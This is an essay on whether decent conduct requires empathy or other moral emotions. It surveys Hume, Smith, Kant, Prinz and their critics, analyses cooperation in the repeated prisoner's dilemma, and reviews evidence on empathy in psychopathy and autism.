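# Empathy and Decent Conduct: Whether a Capable Agent Needs Moral Emotions, and Whether Empathy Is a Useful Learned Heuristic

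## What empathy, compassion and decent conduct mean

Empathy, in its broadest sense, is the capacity to grasp or share what another person thinks and feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the term into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Earlier writers used the word "sympathy". David Hume and Adam Smith gave fellow feeling a central place in morality in the eighteenth century, and Malbois (2022) points out in *What is Sympathy?* that they used "sympathy" for something closer to what people now call empathy. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who put reason before sentiment, have mostly doubted that morality rests on any such feeling.

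That old dispute raises two questions about moral emotions, which are emotions that concern how people treat one another, such as empathy, compassion, guilt, shame, gratitude and anger at wrongdoing. The first is whether an agent needs such emotions to treat others decently. The second is whether they are an accident of human evolution or a strategy that many kinds of agent would find useful and might learn.

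Both questions are hard to discuss because "empathy" has many meanings. *These Things Called Empathy*, by the psychologist Daniel Batson, lists eight phenomena that go by the name, including knowing another person's state of mind, copying their posture, and feeling distress at seeing them suffer. Researchers who disagree about whether empathy makes people kinder may have measured different things.

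### Five onlookers

A car knocks a cyclist off her bicycle and drives on. She lies in the road with a broken wrist, crying. Five strangers see it happen.

Mara's heart races, she feels sick with alarm, and she hurries away down a side street. This is emotional contagion, in which a person automatically catches another's feeling without necessarily knowing that it is the other's. A newborn who cries because another newborn is crying does the same. Mara then treats the alarm as her own trouble. Psychologists call this personal distress, which is caused by someone else's suffering but is about oneself. The neuroscientist Tania Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, notes that it often makes people want to withdraw. This makes sense because walking away relieves the distress.

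Tobias feels the fright and pain too, but he knows whose they are. This is affective empathy, which means feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it. Singer's definition has four parts: one is in an emotional state, it resembles the other person's, observing or imagining that person's state caused it, and one knows that the other person is its source. Some psychologists require less, including Martin Hoffman, who asks only that one's feelings fit the other's situation better than one's own. His definition would include a visitor who grieves while watching a cheerful child who does not know that it is seriously ill.

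Tobias may or may not help. Malbois argues that shared feeling does not directly move anyone to act. Tobias feels the fright as if he were in the cyclist's position, but he knows he is not, so his urge to protect himself does not lead him to act, just as imagining a lion behind you does not make you run. Shared feeling often leads to concern, which does move people to act, though Malbois concedes that nobody has explained well how shared feeling becomes concern.

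Cognitive empathy, also called perspective-taking or mentalizing, is working out what someone else thinks or feels, with or without caring about it. Suppose Viktor sees that a cyclist is in shock, that she will trust anyone with a calm voice, and that she has forgotten her bag. He speaks to her calmly and steals the bag. Viktor has plenty of cognitive empathy, though the label is slightly misleading because "empathy" suggests knowing a feeling from the inside, and he may have only inferred hers. Singer reports no significant correlation between how strongly people share others' feelings and how well they work out others' mental states, so a person can easily have much of one ability and little of the other. Camassa (2019), in *“I Don’t Want Your Compassion!” The Importance of Empathy for Morality*, compares empathy to a surgeon's skill, which can save a life or end one.

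Ruth feels no fright and no pain. She is sorry for the cyclist, wants her to be all right, calls an ambulance and stays. This is sympathy, or in the psychologists' phrase empathic concern: concern for another's welfare for their own sake, whether or not one shares their feeling. When the other is suffering and one wishes to relieve it, the usual word is compassion. (Some writers keep "compassion" for serious misfortunes, so that a paper cut earns only sympathy.)

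A feeling is *for* someone when that person's good is what makes the event matter to whoever has the feeling. Malbois gives the case of a mother who fears, as she boards a plane, that it will crash and leave her children without her. The crash would happen to her, but she is afraid for them. A man who dreads his ex-partner's getting hurt only because someone has to mind the children that weekend is afraid for his own plans, even though the accident would happen to the ex-partner. Ruth's feeling passes this test. Malbois also uses this idea to explain why sympathy motivates help directly, since whoever feels it already sees the other person as worth protecting.

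Many experimental researchers, especially Batson, call Ruth's state "empathy". The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects in *Is empathy necessary for morality* (2011) that "concern" is the better word.

Karl feels nothing, but he believes it is wrong to leave injured people lying in the road, so he calls an ambulance and stays as long as Ruth would have.

Real people seldom have only one of these reactions. Someone at the funeral of a friend's child may catch the gloom in the room, imagine the parents' grief, feel sorry for them and also fret about a missed afternoon of work, all within a few minutes. Researchers also draw the distinctions differently. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), separates an automatic process that catches feelings from controlled processes that interpret them. But the onlookers show that a person can predict what another feels, share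 that feeling or care about it without doing the other two.

### Conduct, judgement and praise

Ruth and Karl treat the cyclist the same way, and decent conduct concerns how people treat others. It means reliably not harming, cheating or neglecting them, including when no one could punish you for doing so. This standard requires no particular feeling, but it is demanding. One good act is not enough to show that someone meets it, and a man who stops to help only because he has noticed a camera does not meet it.

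Moral judgement is distinct from decent conduct. Viktor may know that robbing an injured woman is wrong, and may say so with conviction when somebody robs him, but still rob her. A small child who brings the cyclist a blanket behaves well, but may have no view about right and wrong.

Conduct also doesn't settle who deserves praise. Most people think a gift made for selfish reasons has less moral worth than an unselfish one that buys the same amount of bread. People have long disagreed about whether Ruth's warmth deserves more credit than Karl's principle, but we can ask which of them would be more dependable over a thousand accidents without settling that. Batson distinguishes the altruistic motive, which aims at a particular person's good, from the moral motive, which aims at justice and fairness. The two can conflict. If there were two injured cyclists, Ruth might first help the one she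 had warmed to, even if the other was more badly hurt.

An agent's concern for others can also be instrumental or terminal. Instrumental concern is caring about others as a means to something else, such as a good name or future favours. Terminal concern is caring about them as an end. The man who noticed the camera has instrumental concern, so he stops caring once the camera is gone.

### What it would mean for decency to require empathy

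People who claim that morality needs empathy may have any of four claims in mind, and Karl is a good test for each.

They may mean that empathy is part of moral judgement itself. The philosopher Michael Slote, whose view Camassa discusses, holds that disapproving of a callous act is, at the most basic level, being chilled by the coldness of the person who did it. On that view, Karl's verdict about injured people in the road is not quite a moral judgement, however he words it, but he still calls an ambulance. The claim could therefore be true even if decent conduct does not depend on empathy.

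Or they may mean that feeling empathy in childhood helps make people decent later. Parents ask, "How would you feel if she did the same to you?", and Hoffman thinks that a child who is asked this often enough learns to feel guilty at the thought of harming someone, even before doing it. If children can learn to be decent only in this way, Karl could be decent while feeling nothing now, as long as he felt something when he was five.

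A third possibility is that empathy supplies the motive. On this view, judgement alone would leave Karl standing on the pavement, and he needs a feeling to move him to act. If so, Karl cannot exist as described. This version is difficult to test, because a defender can always attribute Karl's phone call to a feeling he didn't notice.

Finally, empathy might be a source of knowledge. On Malbois's account, sharing another person's feelings lets us know what they are going through, and concern motivates us to act. Karl might deal with the cyclist's wrist but miss that she is terrified and wants someone to ring her sister. He could also find this out by asking her, so empathy is strictly necessary here only if there is no other way to get the same information.

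Prinz rejects versions of all four. He also rejects the idea that empathy justifies moral judgements. That idea concerns whether a judgement is warranted rather than what goes on in the person who makes it.

The claim that decency requires empathy also differs from the claim that empathy is useful for decency, and the two need different evidence. One person who reliably treats others well without empathy is enough to refute the first claim. The second could be true however many such people there are, because it is about whether agents with empathy tend to behave better than agents without it, or equally well with less effort. Psychologists generally accept a positive but weak correlation between empathy and helping. This is some evidence that empathy is useful, though a correlation alone does not show which influences the other, and it is hardly evidence that decency requires empathy. Even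 if empathy is necessary for decency, it may not be sufficient, as Tobias has affective empathy and may do nothing.

Even if empathy is necessary for people, other agents may not need it, because the reason may lie in how people happen to be built. A human needs a heart to circulate blood, but a heating system can circulate water with a pump. A trait is contingent if it depends on the particulars of one history, and convergent if agents reach it from many different starting points. Concern for others could be convergent because it is a good heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually gives a good result with less effort than working out each case. An agent might pick up such a rule through a learned reward model, the part of the agent that uses past rewards to predict how good or bad a situation is.

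### Cooperation between agents who do not care

To judge how much moral emotions add, we need to know how much agents can achieve without them. Hume described two neighbouring farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Each needs the other's help. "I have no kindness for you," one reasons, and he expects none in return, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) treats this passage as an early version of the game, except that Hume's farmers move in turn.

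In the standard prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs, which *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) takes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, are these:

| Your move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

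Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if your partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if your partner defects. You therefore do better by defecting whatever your partner does, and so does your partner. But if you both defect, you each get 1, when you could each have had 3 by cooperating. The game has this structure whenever T > R > P > S (here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0). Theorists usually add that 2R must exceed T + S (here 6 against 5), so that players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

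Repetition changes the result, provided there is no known last round. If the players know which round is last, both defect in it because there are no later rounds to affect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on the next round. It can represent impatience or the chance that there will be another round, and the mathematics is the same. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect once and then defects forever, a strategy game theorists call GRIM.

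If you always cooperate, you get 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). If you defect now, you get 5 at once and 1 in every round after that, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least one half. With letters in place of numbers, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

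Defecting later instead of now does not help, because after any stretch of cooperation the player faces the same choice as at the start. A defector gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 1/2, all the later rounds together count exactly as much as today, so the losses equal the gain.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, derive the same condition and check it against data from 15 earlier papers with 2,415 subjects. By the seventh repeated game, 49% of subjects opened by cooperating where the condition held, compared with 14% where it did not. So the condition matters, but about half the subjects still opened by defecting when cooperation could have benefited them.

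Part of the reason is that nobody can be sure their partner will play GRIM. The formula leaves out the sucker's payoff S because it assumes the partner is certain to start by cooperating. If there is an even chance that the partner always defects, the threshold with these payoffs rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found in the laboratory that a higher sucker's payoff makes people cooperate more, even when they can talk to each other first.

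None of this helps the cyclist, because she will probably never see the onlookers again, so δ is close to zero, and she is in no state to retaliate. Fear of losing a partner can produce good behaviour among neighbours, but decent conduct as defined above also covers cases where that fear is absent.

An other-regarding preference, one that gives some weight to what another agent gets, could fill the gap. Suppose a player counts each point of the partner's payoff as worth w points of their own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better if w is above two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better if w is above one quarter. A player with w above two thirds therefore cooperates even in a single anonymous round with no threat of punishment. If others can see the preference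 beforehand, it may also serve as a commitment device, meaning something that makes it credible that an agent will not take a tempting option later.

But the same player keeps cooperating with a partner who defects every time. Biologists call a trait evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, rare alternatives cannot displace it. If the points stand for offspring, unconditional kindness is not evolutionarily stable, because a lone defector among such players gets 5 points a round while they get 3 from one another.

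## Does moral judgement or motivation depend on empathy?

Most people who hear about the cyclist condemn the driver who hit her, although they know neither of them and gain nothing by it. Moral sentimentalists, who hold that moral judgements rest on feelings, must explain this disapproval. David Hume and Adam Smith traced it to sympathy, in the old sense of sharing another's feelings. Immanuel Kant described a man who does right after all his sympathy has gone. The current debate centres on Jesse Prinz, who agrees with Hume that morality rests on feeling but denies that the feeling is empathy.

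### Hume and Smith on sympathy

Hume argued that morality cannot come from reason alone, because moral judgements influence what people do and reason by itself never moves anyone. Reason is still needed to find out the facts, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, he held that a purely rational being with no feelings could not make moral evaluations.

Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), compares minds to strings wound to the same tension, where the motion of one spreads to the others. He thought that we infer other people's feelings from their signs rather than perceive them directly, and that our idea of a feeling can become so lively that we begin to feel it ourselves. We can also infer a feeling from its causes. Hume remarks that watching someone lay out bandages and heat the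 irons for an operation would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun.

Hume uses the case of justice to argue that moral approval comes from sympathy, the sharing of other people's feelings. People approve of just conduct in distant countries and past ages, even though they gain nothing from it. Justice is a human invention that serves the good of society, so whoever approves of it is pleased by a means to that good. But a means pleases us only if its end does, and Hume says the good of strangers pleases us only through sympathy. Our approval of justice must therefore come from sympathy. He extends this conclusion to generosity, mercy and other traits that benefit people, because he thinks we should not look for a second cause where one is enough.

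The doubtful step in this argument is the claim that the good of strangers pleases us *only* through sympathy. Ruth, the onlooker who called an ambulance out of concern, wanted the cyclist to be all right without sharing the cyclist's fright. Someone could likewise want a whole society to do well without sharing its members' feelings.

Hume worried more about the objection that approval cannot come from sympathy, because sympathy varies in ways that approval does not. We sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with our countrymen than with foreigners, yet we think a virtue equally good in China and in England. He answers that we learn to judge from steady, general points of view, much as we allow for distance when we see a beautiful face from twenty paces. A diligent servant may arouse more love in his master than Marcus Brutus does in a reader of history, but the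 master does not call the servant the better man. Hume admits that our feelings often do not follow these corrections, and that sometimes we correct only our language. This concedes a good deal, because if the master feels more for the servant and still ranks Brutus higher, his verdict follows a rule for discounting feelings and is no longer settled by what he actually feels.

Hume also separates judging from acting. Through sympathy I may disapprove of something that makes another person uneasy without being willing to give up anything for him. A badly planned house displeases me on its owner's behalf, but I may still refuse him a shilling towards rebuilding it. So even if Hume is right about where disapproval comes from, a spectator could sincerely condemn the driver and still leave the cyclist in the road.

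In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith argues that we sympathize with someone by imagining his situation, and that seeing the signs of his feeling is not enough. If we see a furious man and don't know what provoked him, his rage turns us against him, and we side with the people he threatens. On Smith's account, we approve of someone's anger if we imagine ourselves in his place and find that we would be about as angry. To judge our own conduct, we imagine how an impartial spectator, who knows the facts and has no stake in them, would respond to it.

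Smith shows why his theory needs the spectator by imagining a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man makes some melancholy remarks and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger in the morning. Yet he would be horrified at the thought of letting all those people die to save the finger. Smith says benevolence is far too feeble to explain this. He thinks the man is stopped by "reason, principle, conscience", by which he means the spectator the man carries inside him. The spectator judges by sympathising, so sympathy still has a role in the theory, but the man's restraint doesn't come from warmth towards the victims.

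### Kant's man without sympathy

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who has always helped others because he enjoys making them happy. Then his own sorrows extinguish his sympathy, and other people's troubles no longer move him, though he is still able to help. He tears himself out of this "deadly insensibility" and helps anyway, simply because it is his duty. Kant says that his action now has genuine moral worth for the first time. Kant thinks that a second man, who is cold by temperament and has never felt much for anyone, could also help from duty.

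Kant invented these cases, so they can show only that helping without sympathy is conceivable. Readers follow them without finding a contradiction, which counts against the view that such help makes no sense. But the cases don't show that a person could keep helping this way for years. The grieving man had also felt sympathy all his life before his grief, and may have learned his duty through it. A real person who had always been cold, like Kant's other man, would be better evidence about whether people can learn their duty without sympathy.

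Kant's example doesn't remove feeling altogether either. Kant thought that the moral law inspires respect, which is a feeling produced by reason. Hume held that what people call reason, when it opposes passion, is only a calm passion based on a more distant view. He could say that the grieving man acts on a settled feeling too calm for him to notice. That reply is hard to refute, and it would fit any helper, so Kant's example can't settle which of them is right.

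Kant's claim about moral worth concerns who deserves credit. He distrusts sympathy because it leads to the right action only when circumstances happen to favour it, and this reason is what matters for decent conduct. In his example, grief was enough to end a person's sympathy.

### Prinz on judgement

Like Hume, Prinz (2006) holds that to judge something wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it, and that ordinary moral judgements motivate people on their own. But in *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) denies that disapproval depends on empathy, which he defines as feeling an emotion that we take another person to have.

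Prinz first argues that empathy is not part of moral judgement. An onlooker who empathises with a robbery victim will feel something like the victim's vulnerability and despair, but one who condemns the robber feels anger, which is a different emotion. Prinz points out that this anger need not come from the victim, since an onlooker can be angry at a pickpocket before the victim knows about the theft. Even when the victim is angry, that anger is already a form of disapproval, so disapproval had to exist before anyone could share it. Approval also differs from empathy, because people who receive help feel grateful, whereas people who approve of the helper admire him without feeling that they owe him anything.

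This argument doesn't apply to Michael Slote's theory, which says that to disapprove is to feel a chill at the wrongdoer's coldness, because the theory doesn't involve the victim's feelings. Prinz replies that failing to empathise with the wrongdoer is not a kind of empathy, and that we also fail to empathise with people whose tastes differ from ours, without blaming them. This doesn't fully answer Slote, since a chill is a reaction and not just an absence of warmth. But the chill would have to be hostile to count as blame, and the driver who left the cyclist in the road need not have felt hostile to anyone, so the hostility must come from something other than sharing his state of mind.

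Prinz argues that the anger doesn't depend on empathy coming first, and he collects cases in which people judge without it. A woman who finds that someone has robbed her is outraged, but she does not empathise with herself. Tax evasion and shoplifting from a department store seem wrong to people who have no particular victim in mind. Many disapprove of consensual sex between adult siblings even when nobody suffers. In an example from the companion paper, which *Not By Empathy Alone* excerpts, I eat the last cookie and feel guilty for not offering it to you, even though I can see that you are delighted I had it. Prinz thinks we learn to react to types of action, so once I class something as stealing, I get angry without needing to think about who lost what.

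Prinz's own evidence undermines one of his cases. Most people think it wrong to kill a healthy person for organs that would save five patients. Prinz suggests that this judgement goes against our empathy, because we feel more for the five in total. But he also cites evidence that empathy does not add up across people, and that two victims can arouse less of it than one. Empathy with the one person about to die may therefore produce the judgement. The cases with no identifiable victim do not have this problem, and one good case is enough to show that moral judgement does not always depend on empathy.

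Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, accept that empathy cannot come before every moral reaction, but ask where reactions to types of action come from. Adults can teach children to feel outrage at theft, but also at working on Sundays. They argue that explaining why theft is wrong and Sunday work is not requires mentioning that theft harms somebody, and that people who had never empathised with anyone would hardly care about that harm. The need to explain the difference is a real problem for Prinz, because a morality made of trained reactions needs some way to tell which ones to keep. But a person can ask who gets hurt without feeling the hurt. Prinz says much the same about justification: the harm makes the act wrong, and an observer's shared pain at most draws attention to the harm.

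Isern-Mas and Gomila (2019), in *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?*, object to Prinz's definition of empathy, which requires only that two people's emotions match. They argue that this reduces empathy to something like emotional contagion, and that nearly everyone would agree morality can do without that. Prinz does, however, also allow the match to come about through imagination. On the common understanding, they say, empathy also includes a favourable attitude towards the other person. Many psychologists do use the word this way, but this definition makes the claim that morality requires empathy much easier to defend. The claim then comes close to saying that treating people well requires caring about them, and Prinz explicitly leaves open that concern is highly important for morality, "if not necessary". Much of the published disagreement stems from this difference in definition.

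They also object, correctly, that empathy's faults, including its biases, do not show that it is unnecessary, because a mechanism can be clumsy and still be necessary. But this objection does not address the cases in which people make moral judgements without empathy.

Prinz argues that morality needs emotion but not empathy. He replaces empathy mostly with anger at people who harm others or violate their rights, but also with disgust at sexual and bodily transgressions, guilt at one's own wrongs, and admiration for people who do good.

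Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, doubts that too. The evidence that moral judgement needs emotion comes partly from clinical groups such as psychopaths. The evidence that emotion is enough comes partly from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told American students about a brother and sister who slept together using two kinds of contraception. Many still condemned the pair after admitting that they could give no good reason, and Prinz concludes that emotion alone produced the verdict. Eggers went back to a transcript and found that one student had cited the risk of a deformed child and, on hearing about the contraception, answered that the safest sex is abstinence. That student seems to have had a reason and kept it, even if it was a bad one. Others may have stuck to their verdict out of embarrassment. Later studies suggest that people are seldom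 truly at a loss for reasons, and some attempts to repeat the experiments in which disgust made moral verdicts harsher have failed. It is therefore still an open question whether Karl, the onlooker who helped on principle, must have felt something in order to judge as he did.

### Knowing what others feel

Prinz concedes more about empathy's role in moral knowledge. If I say something that hurts you, seeing your distress may be what makes me realise that I shouldn't have said it. But you could also tell me. Prinz sees no reason in principle why one person could not recognise another's distress without sharing it, just as we know that bats have sonar without having it ourselves. He adds that your distress doesn't settle whether I did wrong, because you may have taken offence only because of a defect in your own values. Empathy is also stronger for people who are close to us or like us, so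 anyone who used it as a guide would condemn a good friend's insensitive spouse more readily than the leader of a murderous regime on the other side of the world.

The philosopher Masto, whose 2015 arguments Isern-Mas and Gomila discuss, thinks Prinz has picked easy examples. Nobody needs empathy to know that murder is wrong, because there is already a norm against it, but most hard cases in ordinary life are different. For example, whether you should tell a friend what you overheard about her depends on how she would feel, and Masto holds that empathy is sometimes the only way to find out. Masto also claims that people sometimes will not do the right thing unless they empathise.

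Passos-Ferreira (2015), in *In defense of empathy*, considers patients who can't answer questions, such as babies in intensive care and people who have lost consciousness. Their carers have to imagine what it is like to be in that condition, and she thinks rigid rules would serve these patients badly.

These are the best cases for empathy as a source of knowledge, because nobody can ask the other what they feel. But they support only working out what another feels, which Passos-Ferreira counts as empathy, while Prinz's definition also requires sharing the feeling. It isn't clear that sharing the feeling helps here. A nurse who has learned which cries and changes in heart rate go with pain may well judge a baby's pain better than a visitor who vividly imagines being a baby, and the baby can't correct the visitor. Cognitive empathy, or some other way to get the same information, seems necessary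 for treating people decently, since someone with no idea what hurts others will keep hurting them by accident. But it isn't sufficient, because Viktor had cognitive empathy when he stole the cyclist's bag.

### Learning right from wrong

Prinz argues that parents can teach morality without relying on empathy, in reply to the objection that adults may manage without empathy only because they had it as children. When a child hits another child, her parents scold her, take away a treat or send her to her room, so she feels fear, sadness or shame, along with anxiety about losing their love. She also sees how angry the adults are and imitates their anger when someone else hits. Prinz says the victim often gets no further attention once the punishment begins.

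Passos-Ferreira doubts that imitation is enough for a child to acquire guilt, shame and indignation. A baby can copy fear and anger because they show on the face, but guilt is harder to read. To understand it, a child must grasp what the other person feels, what the feeling is about, and what it moves that person to do. She thinks that children manage this by imagining themselves in other people's positions, which they start to do at about age two, and that they acquire the moral emotions in the process. Isern-Mas and Gomila similarly argue that to feel guilty, I have to imagine myself in the crying victim's position and see that I am to blame.

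This shows that children must understand other minds to feel guilt. It is less clear that they must also share other people's feelings. A child could see that her brother is crying, know that she caused it, and feel terrible because her mother is angry. Defenders of empathy would say that she feels only fear, not guilt. Her behaviour when her mother is out of the house might show which it is.

Prinz also argues from timing. He says children distinguish moral rules from mere conventions before they are three, whereas empathy plays no active part in their moral reasoning until high school. Borg (2014), in *From ape empathy to human morality?*, re-examined the study behind the claim about high school. In that study, Nancy Eisenberg-Berg gave 125 schoolchildren four stories. In one, a poor village with barely enough food must decide whether to feed a neighbouring village that has lost its crops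 to a flood. This is hard for a seven-year-old, who has to think on behalf of a whole village about people she can't see. Yet even the second-graders often said things like "I'd help because he's hungry", which Eisenberg-Berg herself counted as a primitive form of empathy. Borg adds that children comfort one another by the age of one. The argument from timing therefore fails, although the study doesn't show that empathy causes moral understanding.

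Both defenders limit their claims. Passos-Ferreira accepts that a moral system without empathy is possible and argues only that humans, given how their minds work, need empathy for moral development. Borg suggests that children may need empathy for prosocial morality, which concerns helping people when rules are not the main issue, but not for learning prohibitions. She adds that even if human morality evolved from the empathy of apes, some other capacity might have served just as well.

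### Empathy as a motive

Prinz also argues that empathy is a weak motive. He cites a review which found that empathy is associated with helping only when helping takes little sacrifice. He thinks other emotions motivate people far more strongly. In one experiment, people who had just given an innocent person electric shocks made more than three times as many fundraising calls for charity as people who had not, which Prinz attributes to guilt. In another, 87.5% of people who found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger who had dropped some papers, compared with 4% of those who found nothing. Prinz admits that other studies of good moods have not always found such a large effect. Angry people will also pay to punish those who fail to cooperate.

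Prinz complains that empathy motivates people only weakly, and also that it makes them favour one patient on a waiting list over others in greater need. Persson and Savulescu call this inconsistent, because empathy must motivate people if it can change whom they favour. But the two complaints are compatible. Moving a name up an imaginary list requires no sacrifice, so empathy could be strong enough to influence that choice and still too weak to make anyone go to even slight trouble to help.

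Their positive proposal is that when you empathise with a man who has hit his thumb with a hammer, you imagine a pain like his without feeling it in your own thumb. Because real pain makes people want to end it, imagined pain does too, though less strongly. (Malbois denied that shared feeling moves people so directly.) People can also imagine pain at will. If you learn that you will probably be in acute pain this evening, you picture it at once and look for a way to avoid it. Pain next year hardly concerns you, but you can remind yourself that it will be just as real, and deliberately imagine it until you care more.

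People can do the same for others. If a man's dirty clothes put me off, I can notice that they have no bearing on how much his suffering matters, and make myself imagine it. With a large group, I can imagine one member vividly and remind myself that each of the others is just as real. Persson and Savulescu expect this to reduce the bias but not remove it. They concede that people may devise fair policies better without empathy, but doubt that people would carry them out without it.

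Prinz thinks that empathy works between individuals who are close and cannot extend that far. He would rather cultivate outrage at injustice, because anger can attach to a type of action wherever it happens. He grants that anger can turn into aggression and that we feel it more about things near to us, but he suspects that it gets this bias from empathy. Empathy can't fully explain the bias, because people can also resent the winner of a fair game they lost. Anger also needs someone to blame. If the cyclist had slipped on ice, she would still have a broken wrist, but nobody would have wronged her. Persson and Savulescu make this point about natural disasters and congenital disabilities, and a morality built on anger has no good answer to it.

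In the case of the cyclist on the ice, Prinz can appeal to concern instead of empathy. Concern is what Ruth felt, and it need not match the other person's emotion. If a drug addict is euphoric while taking another dose, an onlooker who shares the euphoria will be pleased, but a concerned onlooker will worry. Prinz suspects that concern motivates people better than empathy does and extends more easily to groups. He denies only that concern is the basis of moral judgement, since we are often concerned about people because we already think someone has wronged them.

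Persson and Savulescu reply that concern, like empathy, fades with distance and fails to grow with the number of victims, and that the obvious explanation is that empathy produces concern. But empathy and concern may instead both depend on attention, which a vivid and nearby victim attracts. They would then share these biases even if neither caused the other.

### What decent conduct needs

Karl calls the ambulance whether or not Hume and Slote would count his verdict as a moral judgement, so their claims don't matter if we are asking only about conduct.

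The claim that empathy supplies the motive is not much stronger, and its own defenders have weakened it. Persson and Savulescu discuss someone who grabs a pedestrian about to step in front of a bus, with no time to imagine anything. They say that earlier empathy has left the rescuer with a habit of helping. That may be true, but it means that empathy is not needed at the moment of action, and the claim is now about the rescuer's past rather than their motive. Something must move an agent to act, but it could be guilt, concern or Kant's sense of duty, and nobody in this debate has shown that it must be a shared feeling.

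Affective empathy is a useful source of knowledge, but a replaceable one. Isern-Mas and Gomila would disagree. They imagine a robot programmed with moral principles, which can reason about values, make moral judgements and act on them. They say that the robot would treat these principles as just some more rules, and would not feel bound by what others demand of it. This objection concerns the robot's inner life, and the robot might still treat people well. But they also say that a creature with norms and no empathy would not know what to do in a new situation, and this would affect how it treats people. This second objection is strong against a fixed list of prohibitions, but weaker against an agent whose principle is to find out what harms people and avoid it, provided the agent is good at finding out.

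The remaining question is whether moral development depends on empathy. Prinz's objections don't refute Passos-Ferreira's claim that human beings need empathy to become moral agents, but the claim is still an unproven hypothesis about one species. If she is right, people need empathy to become decent, even if they can later act decently without it. Thought experiments can't test this, because the people in them who behave well without sympathy are either invented or, like Kant's grieving man, once had plenty of it. Testing it requires a record of how real people who have shared little of what others feel since childhood treat those around them.

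## Psychopathy and autism as test cases

Philosophers who want real cases instead of Kant's invented ones have mostly turned to psychopathy. Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* describes it as a personality disorder that combines antisocial behaviour, such as threats or repeated crime, with shallow emotions, little empathy and an inability to feel guilt. People with the disorder are not usually sadists. Clinicians mostly assess it with the psychologist Robert Hare's revised Psychopathy Checklist. They score a person 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, and commonly set the threshold at 25 or 30 out of 40.

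*Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation* (Denham, 2011) retells the case of Dan, who had a successful career in the media and whom people found lively and entertaining. When he was in high school, his best friend died of leukaemia. Everyone else cried at the funeral, but Dan noticed he felt nothing. He thought about it that night, decided he wouldn't miss his parents either, and went to sleep. He could talk about right and wrong like anyone else, but he lied constantly and felt no remorse.

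Cases like his suggest an argument:

1. Psychopaths lack empathy.
2. They reason as well as other people do.
3. They treat others badly.
4. So decent conduct needs empathy, and reasoning is not enough.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because people with psychopathy might also lack something else, such as fear or guilt, and behave badly for that reason. The argument works only if lack of empathy explains their conduct better than anything else does.

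Kennett's *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002) offered a rival explanation. She argued that many autistic people also have trouble with empathy, yet are often conscientious. If two groups lack empathy and only one behaves badly, lack of empathy can't explain the bad behaviour. Kennett thought the difference was concern for reasons. On her account, autistic people want to know what they ought to do and then do it because they ought to, much as Kant's grieving man did, whereas psychopaths do not care what they ought to do.

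### How much empathy people with psychopathy have

Clinicians assess psychopathy with a checklist that includes lack of empathy, so the claim that psychopaths lack empathy is partly true by definition. To learn more, researchers have to measure empathy separately.

People with psychopathy are usually pictured as being like Viktor, who understood the cyclist's state well and used it to steal her bag. Bollard (2013) collects the evidence for this picture in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*. The psychologist James Blair and colleagues asked 25 people with psychopathy and 25 others of the same age and intelligence to explain the actions of characters in stories, which required working out what the characters were thinking. The two groups did equally well. In other experiments, people with psychopathy showed unusually weak bodily reactions to distressed faces and voices. They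 correctly classed pictures of one person attacking another as moral violations, but the brain regions most involved in emotion did not respond as other people's did. This evidence suggests that people with psychopathy have normal cognitive empathy but low affective empathy.

*Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?*, a more recent review by Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025), casts doubt on this. It covers 66 studies that tested the empathy of 5,711 people whom clinicians had assessed with versions of the checklist. Of the 1,672 results reported, 1,490 (89.11%) showed no statistically significant link between psychopathy and empathy. The other 10.89% were significant, whereas about 5% would be expected by chance at the usual threshold if there were no link at all. Larsen and colleagues suspect that many of the significant results arose because researchers can choose among several ways of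 analyzing the same data. They conclude that nobody should infer a lack of empathy from a high checklist score, an inference that can lead to harsher sentences.

Other reviewers do find a difference. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Groups with high psychopathy scores were 0.40 of a standard deviation lower than comparison groups in affective empathy, and 0.22 lower in cognitive empathy. Even the larger gap leaves a lot of overlap. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the comparison group shared other people's feelings less than the average person in the high-scoring group did.

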